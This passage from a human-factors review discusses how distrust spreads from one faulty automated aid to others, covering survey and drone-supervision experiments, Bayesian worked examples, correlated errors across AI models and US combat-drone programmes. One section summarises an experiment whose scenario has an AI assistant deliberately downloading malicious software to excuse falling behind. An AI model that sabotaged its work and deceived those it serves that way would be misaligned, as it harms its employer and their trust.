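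Two surveys that included people as well as devices give better evidence. In Mehta and Rice's survey, the oxygen masks failed. In *Does a SWT Reverse Contagion Effect Exist from Humans to Automation?*, Mehta, Chauhan and colleagues (2019) tested whether distrust also spreads from people to devices. They asked 400 people, about half from the United States and half from India, to imagine that their plane began to descend unexpectedly. The pilot then admitted causing the descent by mistake and said that there was no emergency and that the crew would correct it. A control group imagined the same flight with only a routine announcement.

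The pilot's mistake lowered trust in the other people and in the automation. The effect without the pilot's own ratings (partial eta squared of 0.19) was about as large as the effect in the earlier survey without the masks (0.18). On average, the automation did not look better to respondents next to a fallible human. Mehta and colleagues regard this as their most important finding and infer that passengers are not ready for more automated aircraft. That inference goes beyond the data, because the survey did not ask about such aircraft. Some respondents may also have doubted the pilot's explanation and suspected the autopilot, since an autopilot can make a plane descend.

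The table compares the two surveys. The effects are correlations between reading about the failure and trust, so a more negative number means a larger loss of trust. They exclude the masks in the first survey and the pilot in the second. The last column, calculated from the published figures, shows the part of each effect mediated by respondents' feelings about the scenario.

| What failed | Respondents | What they rated | Effect on trust | Part through feelings |
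|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen masks | Indian | Other devices | −0.35 | 49% |
| Oxygen masks | Indian | People | −0.32 | 57% |
| Oxygen masks | American | Other devices | −0.52 | 75% |
| Oxygen masks | American | People | −0.44 | 112% |
| Pilot | Indian | Devices | −0.26 | 78% |
| Pilot | Indian | Other people | −0.36 | 65% |
| Pilot | American | Devices | −0.48 | 94% |
| Pilot | American | Other people | −0.55 | 97% |

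In both countries, the failed device lowered trust in other devices more than in people, and the pilot's mistake lowered trust in other people more than in devices. Distrust therefore seems to spread more easily between things of the same kind. The differences are modest but statistically significant in both surveys.

Similarity may not be the reason. The co-pilot and flight attendants work with the pilot, so respondents may have thought the whole crew shared responsibility for the mistake. A survey could separate these explanations by choosing devices more carefully. After a false mask alarm, for example, it could ask about the cabin-pressure sensors, which have a related function, and the reading lights, which sit beside the masks but have nothing to do with oxygen. A larger loss of trust in the sensors would suggest that people group devices by function, while a larger loss of trust in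 the lights would suggest that they group them by location.

The surveys also don't establish how far people think the system extends, because everything respondents rated belonged to the same airline or the same car. Winter, Rice and Reid wonder whether battery trouble in Boeing's 787 Dreamliner makes people trust the aircraft's other functions less, or Boeing itself. To find the limit, researchers would have to ask about something outside the airline or car, such as another airline's autopilot. If trust in that also fell, people would be either reacting to aviation in general or answering every question more negatively after reading about an alarming flight.

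### The part played by feelings

A bad mood could lower trust even if the respondent has no belief about which devices belong together. Someone who feels uneasy about the flight might give everything on it a lower rating. Devices would then lose trust because they were on the plane when the oxygen masks fell, even if they had nothing to do with the masks.

Several results in the table fit this account. Among Americans, feelings accounted for three quarters of the loss of trust in other devices after the mask failure and nearly all of the loss after the pilot's mistake. The figure of 112% means that, once feelings were taken into account, the failure was estimated to raise trust slightly, by an amount well within the range of chance. Americans also reacted more strongly than Indians to the mask scenario and lost more trust. Their average feelings were 1.16 without the failure and −1.30 with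 it, compared with 1.03 and −0.51 among Indians.

Feelings explain less of the Indian results. They did not account for all the trust that Indian respondents lost in the other devices when the masks failed (remaining effect −0.18) or in the other people when the pilot erred (−0.13). Both remaining effects were statistically significant, and both were on ratings of the same kind of thing, device or person, as the one that failed. This would make sense if distrust spread in two ways, through a general unease that affects trust in everything on board and through a narrower belief that similar things may share a weakness.

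Rice and colleagues treated feelings as a personal trait. In their two surveys, negative feelings when automation fails predicted 21% and 18% of the variation in the spread of distrust, and 16% and 15% of the variation in lost trust in the device that had failed. People who dislike automation failures therefore seem to lose trust in neighbouring devices as well as the faulty one. Fear of flying was not a significant predictor, which counts against the idea that the flight survey simply picked out nervous flyers.

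These analyses used only respondents who read about a failure, about 49 people in the first survey and 61 in the second. Rice and colleagues tested 12 possible predictors in the first survey. If all 12 were independent and unrelated to the outcome, there would be about a 46% chance that at least one would appear significant at the 5% level. The link with negative feelings is less likely to be a chance result, because it was significant at the 0.001 level and appeared again in the second survey.

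The absence of other predictors is much less informative. With 49 people, a characteristic that explained 5% of the variation would reach significance only about one time in three, so surveys of this size would usually miss any modest influence of age or experience with automation. The result is therefore weak evidence for Rice and colleagues' interpretation that system-wide trust occurs regardless of characteristics such as gender, age and income.

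Respondents described their feelings after rating their trust, so lost trust may have caused some of the reported feelings, as in Mehta and Rice's survey. Asking about feelings a week before the scenario would remove this problem. Researchers could also change the mood by describing the same mask failure as frightening in one version and as a harmless nuisance in another. If feelings cause distrust to spread, the frightening version should lower trust in the landing gear more, even though both versions contain the same information about the aircraft.

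### From passengers to working operators

Unlike operators, the people in these surveys never see the other devices at work. A survey can therefore show what people assume about an unfamiliar device, but not whether those assumptions would last once they had seen it work.

Survey respondents can also give every device the lowest rating without doing any extra work, while an operator who distrusts four drones has to check all their photographs. This extra work might make operators more selective about which aids they doubt. It might equally leave their attitude unchanged and only make them check less often than their distrust would suggest.

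The questionnaire may encourage respondents to connect the devices. Someone who reads that the oxygen masks failed and is then asked to rate the flaps may assume that the researchers consider the failure relevant to the flaps. Using separate groups for the two scenarios reduces this problem, because each respondent sees only one version and so has less chance to guess what the researchers expect. But the assumption can still affect ratings in the group that reads about the failure, and only in that group.

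The size of the effect also depends heavily on the respondents. Almost the same scenario had a much larger effect on Americans than on Europeans (a partial eta squared of 0.37 against 0.09). All of them were recruited through an online service that pays people for small tasks, and Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that some of their respondents may never have flown. If the two groups differ this much, neither figure is a good estimate for military drone operators.

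Rice and colleagues accept that people may not act as they say they would, and that trained pilots might not react as passengers do. They reply that contagion of distrust first appeared in people's behaviour, in the gauge experiments. Those experiments support contagion among people doing a task, but the participants were mostly students, and the fighter pilots described by Dolan did not show it.

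Imagined failures probably matter most in an operator's first hours with new equipment, when the operator also knows little about it. Blair, Sandry and Rice (2012), in *An Expansion of System Wide Trust Theory Using in-Vehicle Automation*, studied this situation in two experiments. They told people how reliable one device in a car was and then asked about others. The stated reliability affected both how reliable people thought the other devices were and how much they trusted them. Blair and colleagues renamed the idea system-wide assessment theory because people were estimating the quality of unfamiliar devices from a single known one.

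An estimate borrowed in this way should matter less as the operator gains experience with the new aid. Suppose an operator would normally expect a new aid to be right 95% of the time, but expects only 80% after hearing that a neighbouring aid is faulty, and gives either starting estimate as much weight as 10 observed cases. If the new aid gets its first 10 cases right, the operator's estimate rises to 90%, compared with 97.5% if the operator hadn't heard about the fault. After 90 correct cases in total, the estimates are 98% and 99.5%, so the difference has shrunk from 15 points to 1.5.

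Participants in the gauge experiments repeatedly saw the accurate aids being right, yet trusted them less. Either they gave their first impressions far more weight than this evidence, or the faulty gauge's continuing errors kept renewing their doubts about the other aids.

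## Whether it is a mistake to trust the other aids less

Doubting an accurate aid slows the operator down and sometimes leads them to reject correct answers. In the gauge and drone experiments, the experimenters had decided in advance which aids would err. This doubt therefore had no benefit, because one aid's mistakes were unrelated to how the others performed.

Real drones, however, may run the same target recognition software, carry the same model of camera or fly through the same fog. If one of these shared factors caused drone 1's wrong labels, the other drones will probably make similar mistakes, and it would be reasonable to trust every drone somewhat less. An operator who waits for each drone to fail before doubting it will accept wrong labels in the meantime.

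How much less an operator should trust the other drones depends on how likely it is that the fault has a cause they share, and on how they have performed since. The operator can combine the two using Bayes' rule, which updates the probability of each possible explanation after new evidence.

### A worked example

Suppose an operator supervises two aids, A and B. Before either has done any work, the operator considers three possibilities: both aids are sound, with an error rate of 2%; only A is faulty, with an error rate of 30%; or a flaw in their common software gives both an error rate of 30%. (For brevity, the example leaves out a fault in B alone.) A then gets 3 of its first 10 answers wrong.

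| Explanation | Probability beforehand | Chance of 3 errors in 10 by A | Product | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both aids sound | 0.90 | 0.0008 | 0.0007 | 0.03 |
| Only A faulty | 0.08 | 0.267 | 0.0213 | 0.78 |
| Both faulty through shared software | 0.02 | 0.267 | 0.0053 | 0.19 |

The chances in the third column come from the binomial formula. For a faulty aid, it gives 120 × 0.3³ × 0.7⁷, where 120 is the number of ways to place three errors among ten answers. Multiplying each chance by the probability beforehand gives the fourth column, and dividing each product by the sum of the three products gives the last column.

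The probability of a shared flaw has risen from 0.02 to 0.19, although B hasn't answered anything yet. B's expected error rate, averaged over the three explanations, rises from 2.6% to about 7.4%, and A's rises from 4.8% to 29.2%. If trust matches expected accuracy, B loses 4.9 points of trust and A loses 24.4, which gives a spread ratio of 0.20.

That figure follows from the starting probabilities. The operator gave A a 0.10 chance of being faulty, of which 0.02, or a fifth, came from the shared flaw. Until B has a record of its own, the right spread ratio in this example is the fraction of A's possible faults that B would share. It would be 0.5 for an operator who thought B would share half of them, and 0 for one who knew that the two aids had nothing in common. Neither purely component-specific trust nor a single level of trust is right for all equipment.

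If B then gets its first 10 answers right, the probability of a shared flaw falls below 0.01, because a sound aid does this 82% of the time and a faulty one only 3% of the time. B's expected error rate returns to about 2.2%, slightly lower than before A failed. The operator should therefore lose some trust in B when A fails and regain it within those ten answers. If B got only 9 of the 10 right, the probability of a shared flaw would still be 0.15 and B's expected error rate about 6%.

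More errors by A should hardly affect trust in B. After three errors in ten, the operator is already 97% sure that A is faulty, and a faulty A will keep erring whether or not B has the same flaw. No number of further errors by A can raise the probability of a shared flaw above 0.20. An operator who starts doubting B again each time A errs is counting the same evidence twice.

Even when trust in B is at its lowest, the operator has little reason to overrule B. Suppose the aids label vehicles as enemy or friendly, and the operator reads 90% of the photographs correctly and makes mistakes independently of the aids. When B's label conflicts with the operator's reading just after A's errors, B is right 58% of the time, whereas A is right only 21% of the time when its label conflicts with the reading. The operator should therefore usually overrule A, but accept B's label unless the photograph is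 unusually clear.

An operator can regain trust in B only by finding out whether its answers were right. If the operator accepts all of B's labels without checking them, they learn nothing about B, and the probability of a shared flaw stays at 0.19. Checking B wastes time if the operator already knows that B is sound, but otherwise the operator has to check to find out.

The conditions in which B gave its correct answers also matter. If A failed in fog and B's ten correct answers all came in clear weather, they are little evidence about whether B shares A's weakness in fog. The operator should then trust B again in clear weather but stay wary of it in fog.

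### Which participants were mistaken?

Judged by this example, the informed participants in the four-drone experiment made the clearest mistakes. Both the accuracy figures and the feedback were evidence that the drones did not share a fault, yet these participants trusted the accurate drones less. They might have doubted the figures at first, but a run of correct labels should have removed that doubt. The same is true of the gauge participants who had feedback and accurate figures.

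The drone participants who had neither are harder to fault, because they could judge a drone only against their own reading of the photographs. If someone reads 90% of photographs correctly, even a drone with a 2% error rate would match their answers ten times in a row only 29% of the time. A few mismatches would look like a sign that the drone had the same fault as drone 1, and it would be reasonable to keep doubting it.

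The smart-home students had better evidence, because an assistant announced the result whenever they used an aid. The four-voice group heard about 17 correct answers from each accurate aid, which in the worked example would reduce the probability of a shared flaw to less than 0.001. The group's trust in those aids barely fell, which is close to what Bayes' rule implies.

Survey respondents who imagined a false oxygen-mask alarm knew nothing about how the landing gear or autopilot had performed. Poor maintenance could plausibly affect all of these devices, so some loss of trust made sense. But a spread ratio close to 1, as among the Europeans, would make sense only if nearly every cause of a false mask alarm also affected the other devices, and a wiring fault in the mask system, for example, would not affect them. A bad mood is also no evidence about the landing gear, so the part of the loss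 that came purely from feelings is hard to defend as inference, even if the total happened to be about right.

### Judging all AI systems by one

Recent research on AI has tested whether people's distrust extends well beyond neighbouring devices. In *The AI Double Standard*, Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis (2025) ran two experiments, with 720 and 684 participants. Participants read about an assistant at work, described to some as an AI and to others as a human. The assistant either deliberately downloaded malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind, or followed standard procedure.

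Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to act immorally and how likely its group was to do so. In the second experiment the assistant had a name, Ezal, and the group was much broader. The table shows how much higher the ratings were after the immoral act than after the neutral one. The last column, calculated from the published averages, is the group's increase divided by the assistant's, like a spread ratio.

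| Who acted | Group | Rise for the individual | Rise for the group | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot assistant | Chatbot assistants | 1.90 | 1.19 | 0.63 |
| A human assistant | Human assistants | 2.63 | 0.82 | 0.31 |
| Ezal, an AI | AIs in general | 2.79 | 1.10 | 0.39 |
| Ezal, a human | Humans in general | 2.88 | 0.10 | 0.03 |

In the first experiment, the two groups' rises did not differ by a statistically significant amount. In the second, one AI's act lowered people's opinion of all AIs, while one human's act had no significant effect on their opinion of humanity. Manoli and colleagues call this a double standard and suggest that people see AIs as more alike than humans. They also describe earlier work by Longoni and others, which included 13 experiments with more than 3,000 people. It found that an AI's mistake in a welfare decision affected opinions of other AIs more than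 a human's mistake affected opinions of other humans.

The double standard is not necessarily a mistake. People have met thousands of other people but most have far less experience of AI systems, so one bad example should change their view of AIs more than their view of humanity. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people lack the experience to have settled moral views of AIs. Participants, like the passengers on the imagined flight, also saw nothing of how other AIs behaved. The experiments measured moral judgements about a saboteur, and people may react differently to an AI that mislabels a truck.

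Research on money games suggests the opposite. According to McCombs School of Business' *For Consumers, Distrust Outweighs Trust*, Annabelle Roberts, Emma Levine and Jane Risen ran 21 studies with nearly 12,000 people. Participants whose trust a partner had betrayed were less willing to trust a different person afterwards. When the partner was an algorithm, trust didn't fall, even if the algorithm kept all of the participant's money. Roberts thinks this is because people don't see dealings with AI as social and so don't lump AI agents together, which contradicts Manoli and colleagues' explanation. However, the tasks differed, since Manoli's participants rated an AI's character and Roberts's decided whether to risk money on one.

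Richardson, Sachin and Schecter (2024), in *One Bad Apple*, came closer to the question of reliability. They designed a survey experiment on whether people who see one algorithm perform badly become less willing to use other, unrelated algorithms. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reports that participants did become less willing, across tasks such as forecasting and sorting items into categories. The effect worked partly through what Richardson and colleagues call human-AI collective efficacy, roughly a person's confidence in what people and AI can achieve together. Biswas and colleagues give no effect size, so their summary is evidence that a spillover exists but not of how strong it is.

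Biswas and colleagues studied a single AI with several jobs. Their 240 participants worked with a simulated assistant that was right 30% of the time on grammar checking, 60% on travel planning and 90% on questions about pictures. The order of the tasks varied, and each task had 10 trials. In each trial, participants decided whether to let the AI answer, learned the correct answer, and estimated from 0 to 100 how likely the AI was to be right next time.

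Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. An estimate 10 points higher at the end of one task predicted an opening estimate about 3 points higher in the next, or about 4 in a simpler analysis. Some of this could reflect temperament, since an optimist gives high estimates in every task. But experience with the AI seems to have carried over too. Controlling for AI literacy and enjoyment of thinking made almost no difference, and the AI's actual accuracy in the previous task also predicted the next opening estimate when the analysis left out participants' own beliefs.

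Biswas and colleagues count any carry-over as irrational, because they treat the three tasks as unrelated. That standard is too strict, since the same system did all three tasks and poor grammar checking could be a sign of poor design in general. Biswas and colleagues also measured carry-over at the start of each task, before participants had seen the AI attempt it, which is when relying on earlier experience is most reasonable. Whether a carry-over of 3 or 4 points in 10 is too much depends on how closely an AI's accuracy in one task is related to its accuracy in another.

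Within each task, participants adjusted their estimates in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayes' rule recommended. Such slow learning makes distrust of accurate aids last only if people also give errors more weight than successes, as *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* found with a memory aid. Otherwise, it reduces the original loss of trust as well as the recovery. In the worked example, an operator who moved half the recommended distance would raise their estimate of B's error rate by only 2.4 points after A's mistakes, then lower it by 2.6 points after B's ten correct answers. The estimate would end at 2.4%, close to the correct 2.2%.

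### How often different AI systems fail together

The operator in the worked example guessed that a fifth of A's possible faults would also affect B. A real fleet's own fault records would be the best guide to that share, but researchers have also measured how often different AI systems fail on the same cases.

The measurements most relevant to drones come from self-driving cars. In *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) ran two detection programs on the same street scenes, which contained 187,544 objects. One program used only cameras and the other used only lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. The last column below, calculated from the published percentages, shows how many objects both programs would have missed if their misses had been independent.

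| Distance from the car | Camera program missed | Lidar program missed | Both missed | Both, if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All distances | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

Distant objects are hard for both sensors, but distance doesn't explain all of the overlap, because the two programs missed more of the same objects than expected within every distance band. If someone learns that the camera program missed an object, the probability that the lidar program missed it too rises from 40% to 58%, while the probability that the camera program missed it rises from 54% to 100%. Dividing the 18-point rise by the 46-point rise gives a spread ratio of about 0.40, even though the two sensors work on different principles.

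That ratio applies to one object that both programs tried to detect. It doesn't follow that the lidar program is worse than previously thought. Two aids can fail together because they have the same defect or because they face the same hard case. A shared defect is a reason to trust the second aid less on everything the defect affects, while a hard case is a reason to doubt it only on that case and others like it. If drone 1 mislabels a truck half hidden under trees, the operator should be careful with any drone's label for a half-hidden truck, but has no new reason to doubt drone 2's label for a truck in the open.

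The overlap also depends on the task. *HiBug2* (2025) compared the kinds of image on which different programs did worst. The worst tenth overlapped by 86% on average among four programs that locate objects in a picture, but by only 31% among three that classify images. Target recognition involves both tasks, so if these figures carried over to drones, different programs would tend to overlook the same vehicles but would be less likely to mislabel the same ones.

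Most other recent measurements concern language models, which makes them less relevant to cameras, but they test whether buying from different suppliers prevents shared errors. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, looked at multiple-choice questions that two models had both answered wrongly. Across 71 models on one leaderboard, the pair chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Across 349 models on another, the figures were 42% and 13%. Models from the same company agreed more often on wrong answers, but so did pairs of more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found a similar pattern in simulated financial markets, where two highly capable models from different companies behaved more alike than two weak models from the same company.

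Some of this agreement may again come from hard cases, just as two students who have never met will both fail the hardest questions in an exam. Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026), in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, reanalysed the same kind of data, adjusting for each question's difficulty. Most of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs it became slightly negative. But this adjustment can hide real similarity, because researchers have to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. OpenAI's models seemed almost unrelated when Jo and colleagues analysed them alone, but the correlation appeared once they added other companies' models for comparison.

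Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions. They corrected for each model's error rate and for wrong answers that most models tend to give. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is the maximum, shared failure averaged 0.17 among pairs of models whose writing was most similar in structure. Among the least similar pairs it averaged 0.09, about half as much but still above chance.

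Copies of one model differ much less from one another. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a correlation of 0.68 between the errors of copies answering the same forecasting questions. Ten such copies are equivalent to 10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4, independent forecasters. If ten drones with identical software had similarly correlated errors, their agreement about one truck would add little to the first drone's label.

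A majority vote among different models can be less accurate than the best single model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong on a test of Colombian law chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

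Aids can share a weakness even when different people wrote their software. In a 1986 experiment, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers independently write the same missile-defence program, and the programs failed together far more often than expected by chance. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents from several companies. They ran 48 of the programs through a million tests. Two or more programs failed on 429 of the tests, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. They traced many of these failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification that all the agents had worked from.

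Combining the programs still reduced failures. A single program failed 387 of the million tests on average, while a majority vote among three failed 131. Of the 17,296 possible groups of three, 11,844 had no failures.

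## Supervising drones whose sensors differ in reliability

Suppose an operator supervises four drones, and each labels 100 vehicles as enemy or friendly during a mission. Drone 1 has a poor sensor and gets 70% of its labels right, while the other three get 99% right. The operator takes 8 seconds to check a label and catches 90% of the wrong labels they check.

| Labels checked | Time | Wrong labels caught | Time per wrong label caught |
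|---|---|---|---|
| Drone 1 | 13 minutes | 27 of 30 | 30 seconds |
| The other three, if they are sound | 40 minutes | About 3 of 3 | 15 minutes |
| The other three, with a 20% chance that they all share drone 1's fault | 40 minutes | 18 of 20 on average | 2 minutes |
| The other three, if they certainly share the fault | 40 minutes | 81 of 90 | 30 seconds |

An operator with component-specific trust checks only drone 1, the faulty one. If distrust spreads to the three reliable drones, the operator spends another 40 minutes checking them and catches about three more errors.

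Those extra checks may not improve the results, because people sometimes overrule labels that were right. The three reliable drones produce 297 right labels, so an operator who overrules 1% of them adds about three errors, as many as the checks remove. Checking drone 1 is much safer because it has 30 wrong labels to fix and only 70 right ones to spoil. Checking it reduces errors unless the operator overrules more than about 39% of the right labels.

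Checking a sound drone is also worthwhile only if a wrong label would do more harm than losing 15 minutes of the operator's time. Miscounting a truck on a survey flight probably wouldn't, but attacking a friendly vehicle would do far more, so the operator should check every label that could lead to such an attack. US practice already requires this check. According to Aerospace America's *Air Force pushes Collaborative Combat Aircraft from concept to combat readiness* (2026), software can recommend a target, but a human operator still confirms that it is hostile and authorises the weapon's release.

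If a shared fault is likely, the operator can check a sample before starting the full 40-minute check. Checking 10 labels from each of the other three drones takes 4 minutes. If all three share drone 1's fault, the operator will find at least two errors 99.9% of the time, compared with 3% if all three are sound. The operator can therefore continue only if the sample contains at least two errors. With a 20% chance of a shared fault, this rule takes about 12 minutes on average. It assumes that the operator doesn't mistake right labels for wrong ones, and the sample has to come from the conditions in which drone 1 failed.

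### When the faulty drone gets too much trust

Operators rarely have an extra 40 minutes. If this operator has time for only 100 checks, using them all on drone 1 catches 27 errors, while dividing them equally among the four drones catches about 7. An operator who trusts every drone at the fleet's average reliability of 92% has no reason to check drone 1 more than the others, so 20 more wrong labels get through. The cadets in Foroughi and colleagues' study divided their attention among three unequal displays in much this way.

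Experienced aviators can also fail to adjust to poor automation. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, had 17 US Army aviators manage four simulated tasks at once and let them hand any of the tasks to automation. The automation was 70% reliable in two of the five-minute trials and 90% reliable in the other two, but the aviators used it about equally in both.

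Reliability varied between trials, not between aids within a trial, so the study did not test whether distrust spreads from one aid to another. The faults were also subtle. The experimenters lowered reliability by changing how quickly and precisely the automation worked, which is harder to notice in five minutes than a mislabeled truck. Still, the result suggests that spreading distrust is not the only danger. A display showing a fleet average of 92% might keep the operator's trust in the sound drones high while hiding the faulty one.

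### Combat drones now in testing

The US Air Force is buying Collaborative Combat Aircraft, the kind of drone that the fighter pilots supervised in simulation. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Selects Both General Atomics and Anduril for CCA Production* reports that in June 2026 the service ordered at least 150 by the end of the decade, split between General Atomics' FQ-42A and Anduril's FQ-44A. By September the service had raised its plans to at least 500 by 2032, according to *Fleet Of At Least 500 Collaborative Combat Aircraft By 2032* (Trevithick, 2026).

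Flight tests are at an earlier stage than the simulator studies. In early October 2026, an F-22 pilot controlled an FQ-44A in the air for the first time (D'Urso, 2026, *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time*). The pilot gave this single drone high-level directives (Stassis, 2026, *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*). On 26 October, two FQ-44As flew coordinated combat manoeuvres in Nevada (Καραϊωσηφίδης, 2026, *FQ-44A Fury*). They used Shield AI's Hivemind software, and Stassis (2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*) calls it the first formation flight by these aircraft.

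The drones have also begun firing missiles, which makes a wrong label more serious. In July, an FQ-44A fired one at a digital target in a test that, according to Air Force Materiel Command, kept weapon release under human oversight. *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay* (Singsit, 2026) reports a launch by the General Atomics drone on 2 December.

The number of drones per pilot is still unsettled. In January 2025, Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Now CCAs Can Do Things ‘We Didn’t Think Were Possible’* reported that the Air Force expected to exceed its planning ratio of two per fighter, and that Lockheed Martin said an F-35 could already control eight. *Effects of Trust Calibration on Human-Machine Team Performance in Operational Environments* (Hartzler, Scielzo and colleagues, 2023) cites research that puts the limit for active control at four. In a larger fleet, distrust that spreads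 from one faulty drone leads to more time spent checking sound ones. In the example, with one faulty drone and seven sound ones, checking all the sound drones' labels would take 93 minutes and catch about six errors.

### Showing each drone's reliability

The two views of trust lead to different priorities for design and training. If distrust spreads even when operators know which drone is faulty, telling them won't be enough to stop it. The designer should then remove the faulty drone or have software choose which labels to check, and the operator should follow a fixed sampling rule instead of acting on general unease. If experienced operators can keep their trust in each drone separate, the faulty drone can stay in use. The designer should then show each drone's record, and the trainer should give operators enough practice using it.

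The most useful record would show how often each drone is right under present conditions, such as "infrared camera, fog, woodland: 70%". This would tell the operator where to look and keep a failure in fog from lowering trust in clear weather. In the gauge and four-drone experiments, accurate figures did not stop distrust from spreading, although they made drone supervisors' ratings more specific. Those figures were fixed for the whole session, so the benefit of figures that change with the weather and terrain is an inference.

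Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested a related display. Twenty-eight people, half of them military pilots, flew an F-16 simulator and directed four drones against enemy air defences. For each possible target, a tablet combined the drones' sensor readings into one confidence score, and a score above 80% meant the target was probably real and not a decoy. Participants could also open each drone's readings to check the score. They identified targets much less accurately in missions where the scores were mostly or always misleading (partial eta squared = 0.54 across the missions).

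A display can therefore do harm when its own figures are wrong. A combined score also hides which drone lowered it. If software averages the drones' confidence, three readings of 95% and one of 30% from a faulty sensor give 79%, just below the limit. The software has then marked down three good drones along with the faulty one before the operator has formed any opinion of the drones.

Accurate figures for each set of conditions would require a lot of testing. Three sensors, four kinds of weather and five kinds of terrain make 60 combinations. Even with 100 test cases for each, or 6,000 in total, a measured reliability of 70% would have a margin of error of about 9 percentage points. New software could also make the figures obsolete. *An Inside Look at the Air Force's Robot Wingmen* (Cantwell, 2026) describes the Air Force's aim of flying, sending in criticisms and receiving improved software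 the next day. After each update, the display would need to warn operators that the old record might no longer apply.

In *Avoiding automation surprise* (2025), Grindley, Phillips and colleagues interviewed nine working drone pilots, five from the Royal Air Force and four commercial, about times when they or the system had intervened in automated flight. Pilots complained that old or incorrect sensor data could look current, and Grindley and colleagues recommend flagging such data and showing trends as well as the present state. One pilot kept trusting an aircraft after a problem because "my indications were mostly normal". Grindley and colleagues conclude that clear indications helped pilots keep their trust in different parts of the system. This supports component-specific trust among working operators, but the evidence is only six interview remarks about single aircraft.

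According to Cantwell, pilots first asked for as much data and control as possible, then wanted less as they gained confidence. A simpler display reduces the pilot's workload, but could hide the moment when one drone starts to fail. The display could show a drone's details only when its error rate rises, although nobody seems to have tested whether this limits the spread of distrust to the other drones.

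The record also needs to follow the drone from one operator to the next. Air Data News' *US Air Force tests how small teams will operate* describes an exercise in which personnel at several locations directed an FQ-44A during different stages of its missions. An operator who takes over mid-mission hasn't seen the drone's earlier mistakes and can learn about them only from the display or the previous operator.

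### Feedback and explanations

Feedback after each label lets operators learn every drone's record, but it did not stop distrust from spreading in the four-drone experiment. It may also come too late to change a first impression. Scielzo and Lin's participants learned the truth after each decision, but their average trust was high in missions that began with three good recommendations and ended with two bad ones, and low in missions that began with three bad ones and ended with two good ones. Scielzo and Lin conclude that early accuracy anchored trust. However, the early recommendations made up three of the five in each mission, so average trust would have differed in the same direction even without anchoring.

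In combat, operators may never find out whether a drone labelled a vehicle correctly. They are most likely to learn the truth about vehicles they inspect or attack, and those will mostly be vehicles labelled as enemies. They would therefore discover false alarms but few misses. This could make distrust spread further, since false alarms lowered trust in neighbouring aids more than misses did in the eight-gauge experiment. It could also make a drone that misses many enemies look better than it is. Checking a random sample of "friendly" labels would reduce both problems.

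The Air Force hopes to fill some of these gaps after the mission. Major Trent McMullen, who leads drone tests at Eglin Air Force Base, told Aerospace America that people must be able to question the software about its decisions, as they question pilots in a debriefing. Cantwell reports that developers are working on tools to explain those decisions in "pilot language". A debriefing could show whether a fault came from one drone's sensor or from software that all the drones use, but only after the flight.

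Knowing which part failed and why should help operators limit their distrust to equipment with the same weakness. Some of the pilots Grindley and colleagues interviewed said that working out what had happened restored their trust. When describing a loss of trust, the pilots most often mentioned not understanding the system (17 references). They were recalling incidents that ended without a crash, so their accounts may make explanations look more effective than they are. The oxygen-mask surveys tested only the effect of knowing which device had failed, because their scenario didn't explain why it failed.

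Explanations may also stop working if the errors continue. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) cites work by Esterwood and Robert in which none of the repair strategies tested (apologies, denials, explanations and promises) fully restored trust after three violations. A drone that is wrong 30% of the time makes its third mistake after ten labels on average. There is no reason to repair trust in that drone while the fault remains, but the explanation should protect trust in the others, for example by stating that mud on drone 1's lens caused the errors and that the other lenses are clean. If that diagnosis is wrong, the operator will stop checking drones that share the fault.

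### Grouping drones and removing faulty ones

A display could also group drones by the software and sensors they share. If drones 1 and 2 run the same recognition software and the other two run different software, an operator who suspects a software fault in drone 1 can spend another 13 minutes checking drone 2 instead of 40 minutes checking all three of the others. This is an inference, because experiments have varied the appearance, names and voices of aids but not labels showing which parts they share.

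A drone's appearance will be a poor guide to which faults it shares with others in the Air Force's fleet. The Air Force buys its drones separately from their mission software, which controls how a drone carries out its task. Aerospace America reports that in February 2026 an Anduril drone flew the same tests with Shield AI's software and then with Anduril's own during a single flight, so two identical drones could run different software. The Air Force plans to choose a single software supplier in summer 2027, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. It could then become common for drones that look different, such as the FQ-42A and FQ-44A, to run the same software and potentially share its faults.

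The Air Force has already dealt with a fault in one type of drone. After a General Atomics drone crashed in April 2026, test flights of that type stopped for about six weeks and resumed with a software fix. Grouping drones by type makes sense when the fault is in software that only that type uses. A fault in common mission software would require a wider group. Dust or fog might cause faults in drones from every group on the display, and even different sensors can miss the same objects, as the comparison of cameras and lidar found. Group labels can therefore lead operators to blame too many drones or too few.

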